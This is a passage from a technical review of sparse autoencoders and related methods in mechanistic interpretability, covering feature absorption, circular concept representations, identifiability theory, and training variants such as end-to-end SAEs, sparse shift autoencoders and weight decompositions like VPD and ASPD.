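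Peng and colleagues also challenge the idea that growing a dictionary only divides concepts more finely. In one series of SAEs, the latent for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs the same L0 as the largest. Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption increases with width may therefore depend on keeping L0 low while the dictionary grows.

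### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts could not fit on a single direction even in a perfect dictionary. Leask and colleagues mention a cluster of GPT-2 latents whose combined reconstructions of weekday names form a cycle. Suppose a model places the days at equal steps around a circle:

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
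| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |

Setting Tuesday's first coordinate to zero gives (0, 0.78), which is closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday, so the edit changes the day instead of removing it. Patching only Thursday's first coordinate into Monday gives (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. Patching both coordinates gives Thursday. Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation. No fixed steering vector can do it, because the step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78) and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.86).

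An SAE can still reconstruct the circle using three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at a time. But rotating all three by 20 degrees works about as well, so different training runs can produce different directions. Paulo and Belrose suggest this as one possible reason that SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 in a shared plane. The 80 recurred in almost every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs spanned similar subspaces, as the idea predicts. This is much weaker evidence than finding a specific plane for a specific concept, because the subspaces had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole activation space, and any two subspaces of that size overlap a great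 deal.

### What theory guarantees

Mathematicians have studied for decades when a sparse code is unique. Suppose each activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary D. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference v would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Dv would be zero. A standard condition rules this out by requiring, for some positive γ and every such v,

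‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

In the two-dimensional example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), every code is unique if only one latent may be active. If two may be active, the condition fails because (1.2, 1.6) has two codes. The condition also fails if an SAE gives concepts like the days of the week many directions in one plane.

Learning the dictionary from data is harder than working with a known one. Peng and colleagues prove that if the true dictionary satisfies the condition above and the data contain every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths, then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reconstructs everything exactly. Any smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active latents on some inputs. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every activation contains just one. *Taming Polysemanticity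 in LLMs* (2025) covers the case of more features than dimensions, but says that recovery becomes much harder, or impossible, when its conditions fail.

Language breaks the assumption about combinations, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". For such pairs, Peng and colleagues prove only that an SAE can learn when each feature is active. The directions remain ambiguous, because for any λ ≥ 0

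z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)f₁ + z₂(f₂ − λf₁)

The two dictionaries use the same number of latents, active on the same inputs, so they would get the same labels. But ablating the "short" latent has different effects in each. With λ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1, it removes f₂ in one dictionary and f₂ − 0.5f₁ in the other, and the second ablation leaves the activation with more of "starts with S" than before.

Real dictionaries are also probably too small to hold every feature. Peng and colleagues show that a small dictionary still approximately recovers any feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's size. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, so four times as many latents would double it. Their simulations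 did considerably better than this guarantee. However, an approximately recovered feature can still mix concepts. The hedged "fruit" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the true direction, which would pass most thresholds, but it also includes part of the "apple" direction.

The theorems also assume that training finds something close to the best dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the usual one-step encoder may be too weak to find the codes the theory describes, and that nobody knows whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy the uniqueness conditions. SAEs recover known features poorly in some synthetic tests, which shows that these problems matter in practice even when every feature is linear.

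### Groups and subspaces as mediators

None of this rules out causal claims about groups of latents, because mediation analysis does not require the model to have only one correct decomposition. Ablating a group S subtracts its total contribution,

c = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the latents i in S

so two dictionaries that divide c differently still give the same edit. In the absorption example, the two latents together contribute f₁ + f₂ whatever the value of δ, while the contribution of either one alone depends on δ.

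In that example, removing f₁ + f₂ also removes the word "short", so the edit isn't selective. To remove only the letter, a researcher has to subtract the part of the activation along f₁, which is an edit to a one-dimensional subspace. Finding f₁ takes a probe or another supervised method, so the SAE may no longer contribute much to the edit.

Researchers group latents in several ways. Leask and colleagues link latents whose decoder directions are similar, while Chanin and colleagues add latents to a classifier until it stops improving. The trained masks and hand-made supernodes described in earlier sections are also groups. Comparing directions works well for detecting splitting but would miss absorption, since the "short" latent pointed mostly away from the S direction.

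A group of latents needs to be compared with random groups of the same size and similar activity, as Hoang and colleagues did for their in-context tasks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, and found that ablating top-ranked groups of latents affected its answers only about as much as ablating random groups. Without the random groups, this effect would have looked like successful localisation.

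Sometimes the evidence supports a subspace but no particular direction within it. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when an SAE should represent several related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one shared direction. If k of them are active, separate latents cost kλ, where λ is the penalty per active latent. A shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, where α measures how far the concepts differ from what they share. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

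λ > α²k/(k − 1)

With three active concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Intervening on the individual concepts' directions had effects comparable to intervening on the shared direction, so the paper claims causal sufficiency only for the family's subspace as a whole.

Larger groups of latents are easier to find but harder to understand. There are about 10²² ways to choose five latents from 65,536, so a search can easily find a group that fits its training examples by chance, and only testing on new inputs will reveal this. A group that contains every latent would pass almost any interchange test, for the same reason that a whole layer does. People can read the labels of five latents and check whether they make sense together. With several hundred latents, or a 288-dimensional subspace like the ones DAS used for cities, a researcher may know exactly which intervention changes the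 answer but be unable to explain what the mediator represents.

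## Can dictionaries be trained to find causal units?

If the standard training loss causes much of the mismatch between latents and concepts, an obvious remedy is to change the loss. Researchers have added the model's output, its gradients, pairs of related inputs and ablations to the training signal. These changes affect what a dictionary learns, but the evidence that its units then act as separate causes is much weaker.

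### Matching the model's output

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions. They put the SAE's output in place of the real activation, ran the remaining layers, and compared the new next-token distribution ŷ with the original y. The loss is

L = KL(ŷ, y) + λ S(z) + β D

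where D is the squared error in the activations of later layers. One version of their end-to-end SAE uses D and the other leaves it out. Neither penalises the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer.

In the middle of GPT-2 small, a standard SAE needed about 69 active latents per token. End-to-end SAEs that raised the model's prediction loss by a similar amount needed 28, or 37 when they were also trained to preserve the activations of later layers. A standard SAE therefore uses many of its latents to reconstruct parts of the activation that matter little for prediction. End-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but the latents of the version that also preserved later activations were at least as easy to label as the standard SAE's.

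Without D, however, the later activations moved far from their original values, and two training runs learned quite different latents. The SAE was producing the same output through different intermediate activations. For example, suppose the output is h₁ + h₂ and the second coordinate is always zero on natural inputs. An SAE that turns (3, 0) into (0, 3) preserves the output exactly, but through a coordinate that the model never uses. Adding D brought the later activations about as close to the originals as a standard SAE does, and separate runs again learned similar latents.

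An SAE that preserves both the output and the route can still have mixed latents. In the earlier verb example, two latents each mixed number with tense but together reconstructed the activation exactly, so KL and D would both be zero. Training never removes one latent while keeping the other, so the loss doesn't penalise the mixing. The sparsity penalty also favours combined latents such as "blue square", which preserve the output as well as separate ones do.

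The interventions reported so far are consistent with this. In Chaudhary and Geiger's city experiment, both end-to-end SAEs separated country from continent less well than plain neurons did.

### Selecting latents by gradient

Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, kept the reconstruction loss but changed which latents can be used in the reconstruction. They first measured how much an error's direction matters and found that the effect of a disturbance on the model's loss varied by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on its direction. The disturbance's length predicted the effect poorly.

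Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that ranks latents by

score = z(1 + β|g·d|)

where g is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy loss. The second part of the score is the size of the latent's attribution, multiplied by β. They set β to 100,000. Suppose one latent has a value of 2 and |g·d| = 0.00001, while another has a value of 0.5 and |g·d| = 0.0001. Ordinary TopK prefers the first. Here the scores are 4 and 5.5, so the second wins, and training updates only the winners.

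To test the latents, they added decoder directions to GPT-2's activations and measured the probability of the tokens that each direction points towards. On average, these tokens gained more than five times as much probability with the gradient SAE's latents as with the TopK SAE's. The strongest latents in the two SAEs were about equally strong, and most of the difference came from the gradient SAE having fewer latents with no effect. Three human raters found the two SAEs' latents similarly interpretable.

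This is an improvement in influence, but weaker evidence of selectivity. The steered model also gave less added probability to all other tokens, but probabilities must sum to one, so a larger gain for the intended tokens leaves less for the rest. The test covers only single tokens and provides little evidence about broader concepts such as tense or sentiment.

The gradient also depends on the actual next token, which the model hasn't read yet, so whether a latent counts as active depends partly on the right answer. This may inflate the SAE's score for preserving predictions, and it makes it harder to treat the latent's value as something the model itself computes. It doesn't affect the steering result, which uses only the decoder directions.

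### Latents that track a grammar but do nothing

Formal languages allow a cleaner test because researchers know which variables the text requires. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small two-block transformers on matched brackets, arithmetic expressions with the operator in front, and a simple fragment of English. They then trained SAEs on the output of the first block.

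One latent in the arithmetic model was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. If the model used this latent as a counter, forcing it on should have made the model stop after one expression. The researchers set the latent to zero, to its maximum and to minus its maximum in four unfinished sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly the number needed every time. Changing a latent for adjectives in the English model also had essentially no effect. Other latents may have carried the same information, or the second block may have recomputed it from the earlier tokens.

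To encourage latents with effects, they added a loss based on pairs of tokens. Let l₁ and l₂ be the SAE's codes for two tokens in the same sequence, and let g now stand for everything from the decoder to the logits. The new term penalises the squared difference between

g(λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂) and λg(l₁) + (1 − λ)g(l₂)

for a random λ between 0 and 1. If the logit of some word is 2 for one token and 6 for the other, a code halfway between them should give 4. The second token is always the one with the nearest code, so the change stays small.

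After this training, the latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs did have effects in the expected direction. An adjective in this grammar must precede a noun, so raising the adjective latent should make nouns more likely. However, the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the latent began to have an effect. Menon and colleagues connect this to the difficulty of separating correlated variables, but they intervened at every token, and a latent that means "a noun comes next" should produce ungrammatical text when it is on everywhere.

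The method found nothing comparable for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, and it failed on brackets and arithmetic. This is because the loss rewards the model for responding linearly to a code, which suits variables that an MLP can read directly. What may follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object, and determining that requires attention, a much less linear operation.

The term also doesn't directly reward latents for representing separate causes. If everything after the SAE were linear, the term would be zero for every dictionary, including one with random directions. Training with it can make latents more influential without separating the causes mixed within them.

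### Learning from differences

Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which appeared earlier in the selectivity tests, come with a mathematical guarantee. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, train them on δ, the difference between the activations of two texts. Two sentences might differ in tense and topic but share their voice and sentiment, so the difference involves fewer concepts than either sentence does. The training problem is to

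minimise the average of ‖δ − δ̂‖², subject to an average L0 of at most β

In practice they use L1 instead of L0. The encoder has no threshold, so a latent can take negative values when a concept disappears.

The method is identifiable under the theorem's assumptions, meaning enough data determines the true concept directions up to order and scale. Suppose language and gender each change alone in a third of the pairs and change together in the rest. Reconstructing the differences with the true directions f₁ and f₂ takes an average of 1.33 active latents per pair. The mixed directions f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ can also reconstruct every difference, but they generally need both latents, for an average of 2. Sparsity therefore selects the true directions. If the concepts always changed together, both dictionaries would need two latents, and sparsity could not distinguish them.

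Besides this kind of variety, the theorem requires concepts to lie along linear directions. The directions of concepts that vary within pairs must be linearly independent, which rules out superposition among those concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, although Joshi and colleagues mention a weaker, more technical condition that would suffice.

The absorption example shows why the last requirement matters. If "short" makes up 5% of inputs and other S words 20%, random pairs differ only in "short" 2% of the time, only in "starts with S" 30% of the time, and in both 7.5% of the time. A dictionary with the correct directions needs an average of 0.47 latents per pair. An absorbing dictionary with the directions f₁ and f₁ + f₂ needs only 0.415, because one latent covers the pairs that differ in both concepts. If the two concepts varied in strength independently, those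 pairs would need two latents in either dictionary, and the absorbing dictionary would average 0.49, more than the correct one. Training on differences therefore doesn't by itself remove absorption for concepts that are either present or absent.

The tests on Gemma-2-2B were encouraging for identification. When two concepts were correlated, the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching latent was 0.90 for the SSAE and 0.58 for a Gemma Scope SAE. On refusal data, the two scored almost the same (0.62 and 0.61), while a supervised probe reached 0.90.

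In steering, SSAE directions matched the real differences between paired texts more closely than SAE directions did, especially for correlated concepts. An English-to-French direction learned from occupation words also worked on words for household objects. In biographical text, the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than the Gemma Scope latent did, but pronoun counts don't measure what else changed. Giving the SSAE more latents than there were varying concepts made steering more accurate, even though identification got substantially worse.

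Mueller and colleagues found a similar gap between identifying concepts and steering selectively. SSAEs identified concepts about as well when science and positive sentiment were completely correlated in the training data as when the two were not. But steering with SSAEs was, on average, less selective than steering with TopK latents. The SSAE edits and the probes were both at the model's last layer, so later processing can't explain the side effects. Either the steering directions mixed concepts or the probes responded to more than their own concept.

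### Searching for the smallest change in behaviour

*Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, starts from the model's behaviour instead. Suppose a model judges from a biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for doctors and no for painters, but its answer for accountants depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour: high-income jobs, low-income jobs, and medium-income jobs held by men or by women. Moving between the last two requires changing only the gender, while moving from low to high requires changing the occupation. The method looks for the concepts that must change between classes, without being given their names.

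The method compresses the model's final activation into a few numbers that must predict the behaviour class. For each pair of classes, it learns a shift in one of those numbers that must turn some example of one class into some example of the other. Each number must be shifted for at least one pair. The method recovers the concepts up to order and scale if the log-odds of the classes are linear in the concepts and, for every concept, some pair of classes has examples that differ only in that concept.

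In a test with real biographies and simulated answers, the two numbers learned from Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.86 on a measure of whether each captured only one concept. The best pair of SAE latents scored 0.76, even when gender and occupation labels guided the choice of latents. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because only its training used the behaviour classes.

Goyal and colleagues also applied the method to Llama's refusals, grouping prompts by how likely the model was to refuse them. They interpreted the two resulting numbers as harmfulness and topic. But they didn't change either number inside the model to see whether refusals changed, and left steering to future work. The biography test doesn't show the effect of such a change either, because the simulated answers did not come from Llama. The concepts are causal in the assumed model of the behaviour, but that is not yet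 evidence that they mediate anything in the network.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

All of these methods describe what passes through the network. Others divide the weights that do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

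W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

For an input x, a component computes v·x and outputs that multiple of u. A separate network predicts each component's importance g, between 0 and 1, on every token. Training multiplies each component by a number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A component with g = 0 can therefore be removed partly or entirely, while one with g = 1 must be kept in full. Some multipliers are random, and others come from a search for the combination that damages the output most. Further penalties keep the importances low and the components rarely needed.

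VPD makes ablation part of training. Suppose two components add 3 and −3 to the same logit. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that tested only the joint removal might discard them. VPD also tests removing one without the other, which changes the logit by 3, so it must treat both as important. The same test would expose the kind of cancellation that made some SAE latents look important only when researchers ablated them one at a time.

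But training ablates components only to the extent that they are rated unimportant. Components with full importance always stay in place, so training doesn't test whether removing one would change a single behaviour or several. Bushnaq and colleagues report signs that some components took part in two unrelated computations, one when v·x was positive and the other when it was negative.

VPD decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 live components, of which around 205 mattered on an average token. Keeping only those raised the cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. The components were not robust to a determined search for bad combinations, with the KL divergence from the original output reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. VPD needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same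 loss, but this advantage vanished when both methods were trained on the same objective. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested weight components in larger models. Their method, ASPD, pairs each component with one latent of an SAE-like dictionary so that the two switch on and off together. It trains the dictionary to reconstruct activations and the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output.

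For the test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and picked one of its latents as a target. They removed the components with the largest estimated effect on that latent, then divided the change in the target by the change in the other latents. The table compares this ratio with the ratio from removing the same number of random components, which would be 1.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
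|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with a local reconstruction loss | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

VPD did no better than chance, but the test is poorly suited to it. The test measures effects on SAE latents, which resemble what ASPD trains on, while VPD trains to preserve the model's final output. VPD's components in Gemma were also no more interpretable than chance, which suggests that its training failed there, not just that its units were unselective. The result shows that VPD doesn't yet scale well, but it is weaker evidence about VPD's components in the small model, where they were interpretable.

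ASPD's success is also only relative, since on Qwen the target changed about 5% as much as the other latents. In GPT-2, however, removing one pair of ASPD's components largely suppressed a known attention pattern in the circuit that predicts which name comes next, so at least some components have predictable effects.

Cao and colleagues wanted a loss that would remove each component in turn, measure its effect on every latent, and train each component to affect only a few latents. With 36,864 components and as many latents, this would mean measuring about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD uses the shared switch as a substitute that needs less compute. It had the best intervention results of the weight decompositions, although it was not trained on interventions. Adding VPD's ablation loss to the transcoder version generally made it worse.

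### What the extra signal costs

| Method | Extra training signal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end SAE | Output distribution | 2–3.5 times the training time |
| Gradient SAE | Gradient of the model's loss | A backward pass even after training |
| Menon and colleagues' loss | Pairs of tokens | Misses variables that depend on attention |
| SSAE | Pairs of texts | Finds only concepts that vary within pairs |
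| Causal differentiating concepts | Classes of behaviour | Needs a new search for each behaviour |
| VPD | Random and adversarial ablations | Many altered runs |
| ASPD | Activations and the matrix's output | Trains no causal effects directly |

The limits these methods place on what can be found are often a bigger drawback than the compute they need. Olmo and colleagues noticed no significant slowdown on GPT-2, and SSAEs can use randomly paired texts without labels. But the SSAE theorem allows at most as many varying concepts as the activation has dimensions, or 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B, while public SAEs for that model have up to a million latents. Goyal and colleagues' method is more restrictive, because someone has to choose the behaviour, divide it into classes and decide how many concepts to look for.

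End-to-end and gradient SAEs don't require researchers to choose a behaviour in advance, but they measure importance by the average effect on ordinary text, which gives rare latents little weight. Training on a particular behaviour would give more weight to the latents behind it, but researchers would have to know about the behaviour first.
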